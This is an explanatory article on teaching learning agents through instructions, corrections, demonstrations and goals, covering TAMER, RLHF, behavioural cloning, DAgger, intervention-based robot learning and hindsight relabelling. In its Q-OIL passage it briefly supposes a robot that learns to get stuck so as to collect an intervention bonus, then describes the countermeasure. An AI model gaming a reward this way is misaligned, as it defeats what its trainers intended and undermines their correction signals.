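# Instructional feedback: teaching agents by specifying actions, goals and optimality levels

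## How does telling an agent what to do differ from rating what it did?

Instructional feedback is a teaching signal that specifies an action for a learning agent to take, a behaviour to copy or an outcome to reach. Some papers call it "instructive" or "directive" feedback. Researchers usually contrast it with evaluative feedback, which rates observed behaviour with a score, an approval or a choice between two attempts. The agent can be anything that acts and can change how it acts, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot arm or a language model. The teacher is normally a person.

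People teach agents in these ways because the standard alternative is hard. A designer has to write, in advance, a formula that scores every possible behaviour, and the agent then searches for behaviour that scores well. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what formula would suit a robot that assists people at home, and it isn't obvious where to begin.

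*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also uses a household robot as its running example, which helps illustrate the field's basic terms. Suppose the robot has to empty the dishwasher in an unfamiliar home. Its *state* is its situation at one moment, including where it stands, what it holds and which cupboards are open. An *action* is something it can do from there, such as putting the glass in its gripper on the left-hand shelf. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, often by giving each available action a probability. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions, from full dishwasher to empty.

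The *reward function* assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. For example, an agent might receive +1 for putting a glass in the right cupboard and −10 for breaking one. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps ahead counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy with a high expected return by trial and error.

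At best, the robot's owner has this reward function in her head. Metz and colleagues point out that for matters of taste, a true reward function may not exist. Either way, she has to communicate her wishes by other means. She can say that glasses go in the cupboard over the sink, or put one there while the robot watches. She can also let the robot try, then tell it whether she likes the result.

### Ten buttons

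*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the textbook distinction between evaluative and instructive feedback. Pure evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action the agent took. It indicates how good that action was, but not whether it was the best or worst one available. Instructive feedback names the correct action, regardless of what the agent did. If glasses belong over the sink, the instruction is "over the sink" whether the robot put one on the table or on the floor, though the owner may well rate those two actions differently.

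An agent that receives only ratings therefore has to explore, trying actions whose value it doesn't yet know. An agent that receives instructions can skip this, and its problem is closer to supervised learning, where a program trains on examples labeled with the right answer.

If a panel has ten buttons and exactly one is right, a teacher who says "button seven" identifies it before the learner has pressed anything. A teacher who only answers yes or no after each press leaves the learner to find it by trial and error. If the learner never repeats a button, the right one is equally likely to turn up on any press from the first to the tenth, so the average is (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 presses. For n buttons it is (n + 1)/2. The average number of ratings needed therefore grows with the number of options, while one instruction is enough for a panel of any size.

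Yes/no answers make this search easier, because the learner can stop at the first yes. If the teacher instead gives scores on a scale whose maximum the learner doesn't know, the learner has to press all ten buttons to find out whether a 6 for button three is the best score.

Learning from ratings can be much slower when the task is a sequence of actions. With three such panels in a row, three instructions still suffice, while yes/no ratings after every press take 16.5 presses on average. But if the teacher gives only a single yes or no after all three presses, the learner has to search 1,000 combinations, which takes 500.5 complete attempts on average. A "no" doesn't reveal which of the three presses was wrong. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and Kaufmann and colleagues list it as a drawback of rating whole episodes instead of single steps.

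Guidance falls between instruction and rating. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, use the term in its narrowest sense for suggesting a limited set of actions. A teacher who says "it's one of the three on the left" cuts the average number of presses from 5.5 to 2, and the agent uses ratings to find the right one among the three. They place teaching signals along a spectrum from exploration to control, starting with learning from a built-in reward, followed by evaluative feedback, corrections, guidance and instructions, and finally demonstrations. Signals closer to the control end give the agent more direct information about the best policy and leave it less to discover for itself.

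To give the instruction in the button example, the teacher has to know which button is right. The learner avoids trial and error only because the teacher already has this knowledge. Suppose a guest in a strange house wants the hall light on but doesn't know which switch controls it. He can't tell anyone which switch to press, but he can rate every attempt correctly because he can see whether the light is on.

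In practice, people can often judge a task that they can't perform well themselves. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare this to a sports coach who can't perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback. Simulated robots often have many joints and a body unlike a human's, so a person would struggle to say what each joint should do next, but anyone can see whether the robot fell over. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments by Warnell and colleagues in which agents trained on human ratings learned better policies than the trainers' own. They add that the trainer's skill at rating could still affect the result, which seems right.

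A mistaken instruction is also harder to recover from than a mistaken rating. If the teacher wrongly believes that button seven is the right one, a learner that trusts instructions completely will press it forever and never gather evidence that another button is better. Ratings can be wrong too, but a learner that depends on them at least tries other buttons.

### How ratings train an agent

Turning a teacher's "good" or "bad" into a better policy takes some machinery, and two designs account for much of it.

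In TAMER (training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the teacher watches the agent and rates individual actions as they happen. Write H(s, a) for the rating the teacher gave to action a in state s. The agent fits a function Ĥ that predicts these ratings, choosing the one that minimises the total squared error over all the ratings so far:

Σ [Ĥ(s, a) − H(s, a)]²

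In each new state, the agent then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Suppose a robot's owner has approved when it put wine glasses over the sink and objected when it put them on the table. The robot will predict approval for putting a tumbler over the sink too, provided its prediction function treats the two kinds of glass as similar.

Zhang and colleagues explain that TAMER assumes the teacher has a desired policy in mind and rates each action by how well things would go if the agent took it and then followed that policy. The agent therefore needs no separate step to add up future rewards. Whether teachers rate this way is an empirical question. A rival method, COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans), assumes that they rate an action relative to the agent's current policy, praising a small improvement when it is new and giving no feedback once it is routine. Using simulated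 ratings, MacGlashan and colleagues showed that whether such algorithms converge depends critically on whether the ratings match the algorithm's assumption.

Najar and Chetouani report that people who can only give ratings also use them as guidance, to hint at what the agent should do next. The algorithm treats these hints as ratings of what the agent has just done, which impairs learning.

The other design is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in its most common form. Here the teacher compares. In the version that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, people watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. The method assumes that the teacher's choice depends on the total reward R of each clip, with some noise:

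P(teacher prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If the two totals are equal, the teacher picks at random. If A is ahead by 1, the teacher picks it about 73% of the time, and if A is ahead by 2, about 88%. The training procedure takes the choices people made and looks for the reward function that makes those choices most probable. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise the learned reward, the new policy produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

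The learned reward function can score any amount of behaviour that nobody has looked at. According to Zhang and colleagues, people can need to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. But one comparison provides little information. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Tien and colleagues in which reward functions learned from comparisons relied on irrelevant features of the behaviour.

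RLHF became known through the fine-tuning of language models with comparisons, and many people treat RLHF and learning from comparisons as synonyms. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover any human feedback that defines the agent's objective, including corrections and action advice. Under this definition, RLHF includes a good deal of instruction.

### Where the classifications disagree

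Several groups have tried to classify everything a teacher can do. They agree that scores and comparisons are evaluative, but their schemes otherwise differ, mostly because they use different criteria.

Najar and Chetouani distinguish teaching signals by how the teacher delivers them. A signal is a demonstration if the teacher has to perform the task, and advice otherwise. When advice depends on the agent's current situation, it is guidance if it concerns future actions and feedback if it concerns past ones. An instruction is guidance that specifies a single action.

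Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, classify signals by their content. A person gives instruction by telling the agent what to do and evaluation by telling it how well it is doing. A further category, cooperation, covers cases where the person and agent work on a problem together.

Metz and colleagues classify feedback by what the teacher intends. The teacher may mean to evaluate, instruct or describe, or may intend nothing in particular, as when an owner grimaces at a badly wiped table. Describing means giving supplementary information, such as that wooden surfaces of a certain type always need a special cleaner. Kaufmann and colleagues adapt an earlier version of this framework and add "literal" intent, which covers things people do for their own purposes but that an agent can still learn from.

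| Signal | Najar and Chetouani | Lindner and El-Assady | Kaufmann and colleagues | Metz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two attempts | evaluative | evaluative | evaluative | evaluative |
| Demonstration | separate from advice | instructive | starting data, outside the scheme | instructive |
| Correction | corrective feedback, a sibling of evaluative feedback | instructive | usually instructive | instructive |
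| Goal or subgoal | high-level instruction | no entry | goal states are starting data, outside the scheme | subgoals are descriptive |

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks because three of the four columns have a common origin. Lindner and El-Assady also co-wrote the Metz framework, and Kaufmann and colleagues built on it.

Some of the disagreement is harmless and only reflects scope. Kaufmann and colleagues leave out demonstrations because their survey covers feedback given interactively while the agent learns, and demonstrations usually come beforehand. Switching the robot off is a more interesting case, since two different descriptions of it are both true. Lindner and El-Assady count it as evaluation, since the agent can infer that it was doing badly. Kaufmann and colleagues classify it as literal intent, because a person who hits the emergency stop wants the robot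 to stop and isn't trying to teach it anything.

Corrections are the hardest feedback to classify as either instruction or evaluation. Say the robot puts a glass on the table and its owner says "no, over the sink". She has named the right action, which makes this an instruction, but she has also told the robot that it got the action wrong. Najar and Chetouani define corrective feedback as doing both, since it implies the action was wrong and supplies the right one. Metz and colleagues call corrections instructive in intent and, on another dimension, "relative", a label they also give to comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues note that one can read a correction as a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred.

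The content of the owner's remark passes Sutton and Barto's test, because she would have said "over the sink" wherever else the glass had ended up, but its timing fails, because she would have said nothing if the robot had chosen the right cupboard. Her silence would also have been informative, and Metz and colleagues observe that an agent can treat the absence of feedback as tacit agreement. So a correction gives an instruction, and the fact that the teacher gave it also serves as a rating. A learning algorithm can use either or both. Kaufmann and colleagues describe some methods that train on the corrected behaviour and ignore the fact that the teacher intervened, and others that treat the intervention itself as a negative rating of whatever the agent had just been doing.

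Many physical corrections fail the test on content too. An owner who nudges the robot's arm a few centimetres further from a vase is improving the movement it was already making. If the robot had started from a different movement, she would have nudged it somewhere else. She has shown the robot a better movement, but not necessarily the best it could make.

Metz and colleagues' treatment of goals looks more like an inconsistency. They define instructing as communicating "a desired behavior or outcome". A subgoal such as "all the glasses in the cupboard" is a desired outcome, yet they list subgoals under description. The reason may be that they class subgoals as feedback about features, meaning general properties of a situation, and they put most feedback about features under description. Still, by their own definition, subgoals belong under instruction. Najar and Chetouani put them there,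 as high-level instructions that indicate a goal without specifying the actions that reach it.

Following the definition makes more sense than following the list. An owner who says where the glasses should end up is specifying what she wants, just as she would be if she dictated each movement of the arm, though she leaves more of the work to the robot. Saying that the glasses are fragile is different because it neither names anything to do nor judges anything the robot did. The word "descriptive" is useful for statements of this kind.

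### Feedback and commands

People also tell machines what to do without meaning to teach them. "Put that glass over the sink" may be a request about one glass. Whether the sentence works as a command or as instructional feedback depends on what the learning system does with it, not on the wording. It worked as a command if the robot obeys but puts the next glass on the table as it always has, and as instructional feedback if the robot's policy changes so that it puts the next glass in the cupboard over the sink unprompted.

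Najar and Chetouani use the term "decision biasing" for an intermediate arrangement in which the agent lets advice influence its current choice but doesn't change its policy or build a model of the advice. The agent may still learn from the advice, but only indirectly, through the results of following it, such as a reward.

A system by Rosenstein and colleagues, which Najar and Chetouani describe, used an instruction both to alter the robot's current action and to change its policy. The robot executed a weighted average of its own choice and its supervisor's, with weight k on its own. If the robot's policy gave a wrist turn of 10 degrees, the supervisor specified 30, and k was 0.25, the robot would turn its wrist by 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30 = 25 degrees. That blending alone is decision biasing, and without the supervisor the robot would go back to 10. The instruction was feedback in its own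 right only because the learning rule also contained a term proportional to the gap between the supervisor's action and the robot's own, which shifted the policy towards 30 for the next time.

The same distinction applies to language. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish language that serves as feedback from language that defines a task, and note that human feedback can be used to train an agent to follow spoken or written commands in the first place. A prompt to a language model is normally a command in this sense, because replying to it doesn't change the model's parameters. A user who rewrites a clumsy answer and pastes the improved version back into the conversation will probably get a better next reply, but the model itself changes only if its developer later trains on the rewrite.

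## How does an agent learn from being shown or told the right action?

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats the teacher's behaviour as labelled examples. The teacher performs the task, the agent records each state s and the action a she took in it, and supervised learning fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that learned to fly down a forest trail. Its training images came from cameras worn by a hiker, and the label on each image was the direction the hiker walked.

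Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Cloning usually looks for the policy with the lowest *log loss*, summed over all the recorded pairs:

−Σ log π(a|s)

A policy that gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the log loss, and one that gives it a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Many robot actions are quantities, such as angles, rather than choices from a list. For these, the policy can put a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess. Minimising the log loss is then equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the guess and the teacher's action, as *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) notes.

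This loss does not depend on how the task turned out, so an agent trained with it copies the teacher's mistakes as well as her skill, unless someone marks which demonstrations are worse.

### Small errors that grow

A clone can have a very low loss and still fail, because each action determines which state it faces next. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, since getting one photograph wrong doesn't make the next one harder. Suppose the dishwasher robot learned from demonstrations in which the owner always approached the cupboard dead centre. If the robot drifts three centimetres to the left, it is in a state that no demonstration contains. Its next action will probably be worse and may take it further off course.

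Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier bound on the damage. Say the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits, the task takes T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Writing J for the expected total cost, π for the clone's policy and π* for the teacher's:

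J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The T² factor comes from the worst case, in which the clone never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong too. If the first mistake is on step 1, all T steps are wrong; if it is on step 2, T − 1 steps are wrong, and so on. Each of these happens with probability at most ε, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly T²ε/2.

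With an error rate of 0.01, such a clone gets 0.5 steps wrong on average in a task of 10 steps and 37 in a task of 100, about seventy times as many errors in a task ten times as long. A photo-labelling program with the same error rate would average one mistake in 100 photos. For the longer task, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 wrong steps, which guarantees nothing because no policy can get more than 100 steps wrong in a task of that length.

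Ross and colleagues saw the problem in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a person steered around a track that floats in space, and a program learned to steer from the screen image. More laps of demonstration didn't make the program fall off less often, because the laps were much alike and showed little about how to get back from the edge. In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program that learned from it often got stuck against an obstacle, because no demonstration had started from that position.

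### Asking about the learner's own states

DAgger (dataset aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues propose, collects the teacher's instructions in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the agent clones her.
2. The agent runs its current policy and records every state it reaches, good or bad.
3. For each of these states, the teacher gives the action that she would have taken there.
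4. The agent adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and a validation test picks the best of the resulting policies.

The teacher can also control a share of the steps while the agent collects data, so that a poor early policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never visit. In the Mario game, halving this share every round worked slightly better than giving the agent full control after the first round. The average distance travelled was 3,030 with halving and 2,980 with full control, on stages about 4,250 long.

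The kart learned from one lap per round, or about 1,000 pairs. After five rounds it almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did.

The guarantee improves as well. For the best policy that DAgger finds:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1)

u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the middle term is 1, compared with 100 for cloning.

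The most important of this comparison's several assumptions is that mistakes are recoverable. If the teacher could correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small. But if the robot has dropped the glass, she can't, and that one wrong action may ruin the whole rest of the task. If u is 100, the bound is back at 100.

In the cloning bound, ε is the clone's error in the teacher's states, while in DAgger's it is the error that the best available policy would make in the states the learners visited. Learners often visit awkward states, where the right action may be harder to predict, so using 0.01 for both error rates favors DAgger. DAgger's proof also requires a strongly convex loss function or a learning algorithm with an equivalent guarantee. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited data in each round.

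When the learning program has full control, a human teacher has to keep making five steering decisions a second for a kart that doesn't respond to her. This is an odd thing to ask of a person, but a planning program or a teacher model can do it without trouble. On-policy distillation applies much the same idea to language models.

### Is cloning really that bad?

The T² bound became a standard argument against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it is too pessimistic for a large class of cases. Under their assumptions, a clone that minimises the log loss on n demonstrations satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

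J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J now stands for expected total reward, so higher is better. R is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from. The task's length, T, doesn't appear explicitly in the bound. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, R is 1, and a longer task doesn't need more demonstrations. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

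The proof counts whole trajectories instead of single steps. The clone and the teacher visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree in a trajectory is the same whichever of them is in control. The clone loses at most R on a trajectory with a disagreement and nothing on any other.

This is consistent with the older bound. A clone that errs independently on 1% of steps departs from the teacher somewhere in 63% of 100-step trajectories, and it will do badly. But each 100-step demonstration also provides 100 chances to detect such a clone during training, which Foster and colleagues' result takes into account and the older analysis didn't.

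They assume that the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, that her policy is among the candidates, and that the learner uses one set of parameters for all steps. Nearly all practical systems meet the last assumption. With separate parameters for every step, the T² dependence returns, and DAgger can improve on it. If the teacher varies her actions at random, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case also grows with T², but DAgger-style questioning doesn't help in general.

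The second assumption probably doesn't hold for the kart. Its policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, and a human driver's steering is unlikely to be linear in those pixels. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not account for such mismatches, and that DAgger-style methods probably have real practical benefits. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones didn't fall further behind their teachers on longer tasks. These teachers were trained programs, which are more consistent than people.

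So the old argument against cloning is weaker than it seemed. More demonstrations may help as much as DAgger when the policy is flexible and the teacher is consistent. But if the teacher is human and the policy can't quite match her, designers still have good reason to collect instructions in the states where the robot goes wrong.

### Advice to an agent that has its own reward

An agent trained by behavioral cloning learns only from the teacher's actions. An agent that also receives a reward can treat instructions as advice, and it can learn without them in most states. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes three ways to use action advice during reinforcement learning.

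In decision biasing, the agent follows the advice but learns only from the results. The agent can also change its policy directly, for example by treating the advised action as if it had just earned a reward. Or it can learn a separate model of the advice and decide at each step whether to follow that model or its own policy.

The agent can choose between its own policy and the advice model by comparing their confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best actions. Early in training, the agent's own policy might give its top two actions probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, a gap of 0.05, while the advice model gives 0.80 and 0.10, a gap of 0.70. The agent then follows the advice. Once its own policy gives 0.95 and 0.03, a gap of 0.92, the agent follows its own policy instead. This lets the agent eventually perform better than its teacher, and bad advice need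 not mislead it permanently as long as it sometimes tries alternatives.

A teacher can also give advice before learning starts, which requires foreseeing situations instead of reacting to them. Najar and Chetouani call this general advice, and it can take the form of if-then rules, such as "if the glass is wet, dry it first".

### "More to the left"

A robot's owner may not know that its wrist needs to turn 30 degrees, but she can see that it needs to turn further. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar designed COACH ("corrective advice communicated by humans") to learn from such hints. As Chisari and colleagues describe it, the person provides only a direction in which to improve the action, not its best value. A different method, which learns from ratings, is also called COACH.

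A program can convert a hint such as "more" into a training example if the designer fixes a step size. Suppose the policy turns the wrist by 10 degrees, the owner signals "more", and the step is 5 degrees. The program then trains the policy towards 15 degrees in that state, as if she had demonstrated 15. She needs four hints to get from 10 to 30 degrees. A larger step would take fewer hints but could overshoot.

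A rating of "bad" would have told the robot only that 10 degrees was a poor choice. "More" also rules out everything below 10.

According to Najar and Chetouani, earlier work by Argall and colleagues inspired this method. In that work, the teacher looked at a recording of the robot's movement, chose a numerical operation from a fixed menu, and applied it to a whole segment at once. She didn't have to correct every moment separately, but she could make only the changes on the menu.

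### Taking over the controls

DAgger requires the teacher to label every state that the agent visits. In HG-DAgger, the teacher watches the robot and decides when to step in, taking over when it drifts towards an unsafe state and steering it back. The program then trains on her actions and, Chisari and colleagues report, discards everything else.

This wastes the tacit approval in the stretches that she left alone. Chisari and colleagues' own system, CEILing, keeps those stretches and lets her mark the exceptions. It trains on the cloning loss with a weight q for each step:

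−q log π(a|s)

Each step has a weight, q, which is 1 by default. When the robot is doing badly in a way that is hard to correct, the teacher presses a button that sets q to 0, and the program ignores the steps until she presses it again. When she takes over to correct the robot, q becomes the current ratio of uncorrected to corrected steps. With 900 uncorrected steps and 100 corrected ones, each corrected step counts nine times as much as an uncorrected one, so her few corrections aren't outweighed by the robot's own actions. A single loss function thus uses both ratings, which she gives with the button, and instructions, which she gives by taking over. After ten demonstrations, a training session took 100 attempts, or about 20 minutes.

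*DexHiL* (2026) shows what interventions can add to demonstrations. A person supervised a robot with a dexterous hand, controlled by a large model that converts camera images and a written instruction into movements. The two tasks were pulling out a tissue and picking up a plush toy. Over three rounds of training, the person stepped in when failure was imminent, and the system kept the recovery movements as training data. This took 13 minutes of human labour, 35% less than the offline alternative. After the third round, the robot succeeded at the tissue task in 95% of trials, compared with 80% for a variant of DAgger and 75% for the offline baseline.

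With 20 trials for each method, those percentages correspond to 19, 16 and 15 successes. Chance could easily produce a gap of three or four, so the ranking is tentative. The training loss is more informative, because it had settled between 0.002 and 0.008 and then rose sharply when the recovery movements were added to the training data. The policy had learned the demonstrations almost perfectly but still performed badly in the states where the person had to step in.

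HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning) treats human takeovers as experience to learn from, not only as actions to imitate. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues typically start with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. They also train a classifier to recognise success, and the robot receives a reward only when the classifier detects it. While the robot practises, a person can take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm. The learning algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. A correction shows the robot one way to succeed, which it abandons if it finds a better one through practice.

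Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success on almost all their tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The tasks included assembling a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. The success rate was on average 101% higher than with imitation from the same amount of human data, and the robot worked 1.8 times as fast.

Other groups have had more mixed results with HIL-SERL. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that it reached only 10% success on an assembly task after 140 minutes, while the paper's own method reached 62.5% in 122 minutes. In *Res-HIL* (2026), HIL-SERL eventually solved a peg-insertion task completely but never solved either of two cable tasks. Both papers used HIL-SERL as the baseline for a competing method, so the researchers had little incentive to maximize its performance. Still, the near-perfect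 results don't extend to every task.

The operator may be part of the explanation. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions significantly affected how well HIL-SERL learned, and that frequent guidance could be worse than leaving the robot to explore. In the paper's protocol, the operator completes the task herself for the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, she lets it explore until time runs out, and she gives another full demonstration only after five failures in a row.

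Most people don't follow a protocol when they correct an agent. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, who intervened in about 40,000 of roughly 200,000 steps. They tended to intervene when progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed, whereas the usual simulated teacher steps in when the robot's latest action is poor. The robot's actions were about equally good just before an intervention and at other times. The corrections were also worse than full demonstrations from the same kind of teacher, and they often pulled the robot towards a different solution from the one it was learning, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

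Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as hints about where to explore. Their method adds a small reward bonus for the actions taken during an intervention. The robot could then learn to get stuck in order to be rescued and receive the bonus. To prevent this, the algorithm keeps a second set of value estimates without the bonus and uses them to judge the states that come before an intervention. As the robot improves, people intervene less and the bonus fades. The researchers report success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

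A person may not have to make the corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that generates them automatically from a single demonstration. On five of six tasks, it reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a human supervisor. On those tasks, most of the supervisor's corrections probably added little information beyond what was in the single demonstration.

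### Learning what a gesture means

All these methods assume that the agent can interpret the instruction. Normally a designer programs the meaning of each signal in advance, for example by making the robot turn left when someone points left, and teachers have to learn these signals. Najar and colleagues instead let the teacher choose her own gestures, and the robot learns what they mean along with the task.

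A robot can learn what a gesture means from ratings of its actions because the same gesture occurs in many states. Suppose the owner raises her right hand whenever a glass belongs over the sink. The robot can tell that this is an instruction but not which action it stands for. It puts the first glass on the table, and she shakes her head. The robot lowers its preference for "table" in that state, as it would after any negative rating, and lowers the preference for "table" stored for the raised hand by the same amount. Next it tries the sink, she nods, and the robot raises both preferences for "sink". When she raises her hand for a glass it has never seen, the robot already favours the sink.

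In symbols, if p(s, a) is the preference for action a in state s, and p(i, a) is the preference for it given gesture i, every change to the first also applies to the second:

Δp(i, a) = Δp(s, a)

The robot also counts which gestures it has seen in each state, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat herself and one misread gesture does little harm. At each step it follows either the gesture or its own policy, whichever has the larger confidence gap.

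Using gestures can greatly reduce how much the robot has to learn. With 864 states and 9 actions, learning every preference separately requires 864 × 9 = 7,776 numbers. With nine gestures, the robot needs to learn 9 × 9 = 81 preferences and remember which gesture goes with each of the 864 states, for a total of 945 items.

In a simulated object-sorting task, 99% of runs finished learning within 503 steps when the robot had only ratings, and within 103 when it also had gestures. Adding gestures also lowered the maximum number of signals the teacher needed from 563 to 159. But when half of the gestures were wrong, the 103 steps rose to 1,011, so the robot would have done better with ratings alone.

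In a maze, some positions had two equally good routes. A robot that learned from a built-in reward sometimes settled on one route while the teacher was pointing to the other, so it learned the wrong meaning for her gesture. When she gave gestures in only 30% of the positions and no ratings, learning took about four times as long as with no gestures at all. Adding ratings solved this because she could use them to correct the misreading.

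Najar and colleagues also tested a slightly different version on a real Baxter robot that sorted objects on a table. In the harder condition, with 864 states, the robot learned the task within 24 minutes using ratings and gestures, but hadn't fully learned it after an hour using ratings alone. In the easier condition, with 72 states, it took at most 17 minutes with both and at most 36 minutes with ratings alone.

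The first author was the teacher in all 16 sessions of the experiment. He used exactly one gesture per action, and a screen on the robot's head showed him which gesture it had stored for the current state. Another teacher who varied their gestures, or couldn't see what the robot had stored, would probably have needed longer. The nods and head shakes also had fixed meanings from the start, and the robot relied on them to work out everything else.

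## How can a person specify a goal and leave the actions to the agent?

A guest who doesn't know which switch controls the hall light can still show a robot a photo of the hall with the light on. The photo is an instruction because it specifies the outcome he wants. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, point out that people can find examples of success for tasks they can't do themselves, for instance by searching the internet. A person can also use two arms to create an example of the result, even if a one-armed robot will have to reach it another way. However, the agent has to find the actions itself, which brings back some of the trial and error that action-by-action instruction avoids.

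A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a|s, g), takes the state s and a goal g as inputs, so one policy can serve many goals. Holding the same glass, the dishwasher robot moves left if g is the left shelf and right if g is the right shelf.

To train such a policy, a designer needs a test of whether a state meets the goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, write the test as f_g(s), which is 1 if state s meets goal g and 0 if it doesn't. A goal can specify only part of the state. In their experiments with a robot arm, the goal was a point in space, and the arm met it by getting an object within a set distance of that point, regardless of where the arm itself ended up.

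People commonly give the goal as a target state, an image or a sentence. A target state is a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of a box. It is precise, but outside a simulator something has to measure those numbers. An image is easier for a person to supply, and Metz and colleagues mention a desired arrangement of objects on a shelf as one kind of goal state. The robot has to determine whether its own camera image shows the same arrangement. A sentence such as "glasses over the sink" can leave out irrelevant details, but it only helps an agent that has already learned what the words refer to.

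People can also divide a long task into several goals. In what Zhang and colleagues call hierarchical imitation, a high-level policy chooses the next goal and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. A robot's owner might give it the goals "open the cupboard" and then "put the glass inside" without specifying any arm movements.

### Learning from missing the goal

The obvious reward for a goal is −1 for each step that doesn't reach it and 0 for a step that does. This reward describes the task correctly but is hard to learn from, because until the agent first reaches the goal, every action it has tried looks equally bad.

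For example, a robot on a five-by-five grid might start in the bottom-left corner and have eight moves to reach the top-right one. It has to go up four times and right four times, in any order. Only 70 of the 65,536 possible sequences do this, so a robot moving at random has about a one in 936 chance of succeeding. On a larger grid the odds get much worse.

Andrychowicz and colleagues use a row of n switches to show how quickly the problem grows. The agent flips one switch at a time to match a random target pattern. There are 2ⁿ patterns, or about a trillion for 40 switches. A standard algorithm solved the task only with up to 13 switches.

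A designer can add a reward for getting closer to the goal, which researchers call *shaping*, but simple distance-based rewards didn't work at all on the robot tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues noticed that the robot sometimes learned not to touch the box, because the reward penalised it for pushing the box the wrong way before it had learned to control it.

Their solution, hindsight relabelling, is to pretend that the agent was aiming for wherever it ended up. Suppose the robot on the grid goes right, right, up, up, left, up, right and right. It finishes in column 4, row 4, one square diagonally short of the corner, and gets a reward of −1 for each of the eight moves. The algorithm stores this walk and a copy with "column 4, row 4" as the goal. In the copy, the last move earns 0. The robot now has an example of how to reach a square next to the corner, though it has learned nothing about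 which moves reach the corner itself. Because the goal is an input to the policy, what the robot learns about nearby squares can carry over to the corner.

The relabelling is valid because the goal affects which moves the robot chooses but not what those moves do. It requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Such an algorithm estimates the value of each move, so it can drop the pointless step to the left once its data include a shorter route, whereas behavioural cloning would copy the walk as it was.

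With relabelling, the same algorithm solved the switch task for up to 50 switches. Andrychowicz and colleagues then tried a simulated arm on three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. In half of the training episodes for the lifting task, the box started in the gripper. The best version relabelled each step with states that the arm reached later in the same episode, using four or eight of these goals for every original one.

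They also moved the lifting policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five attempts. After they retrained it with random errors added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

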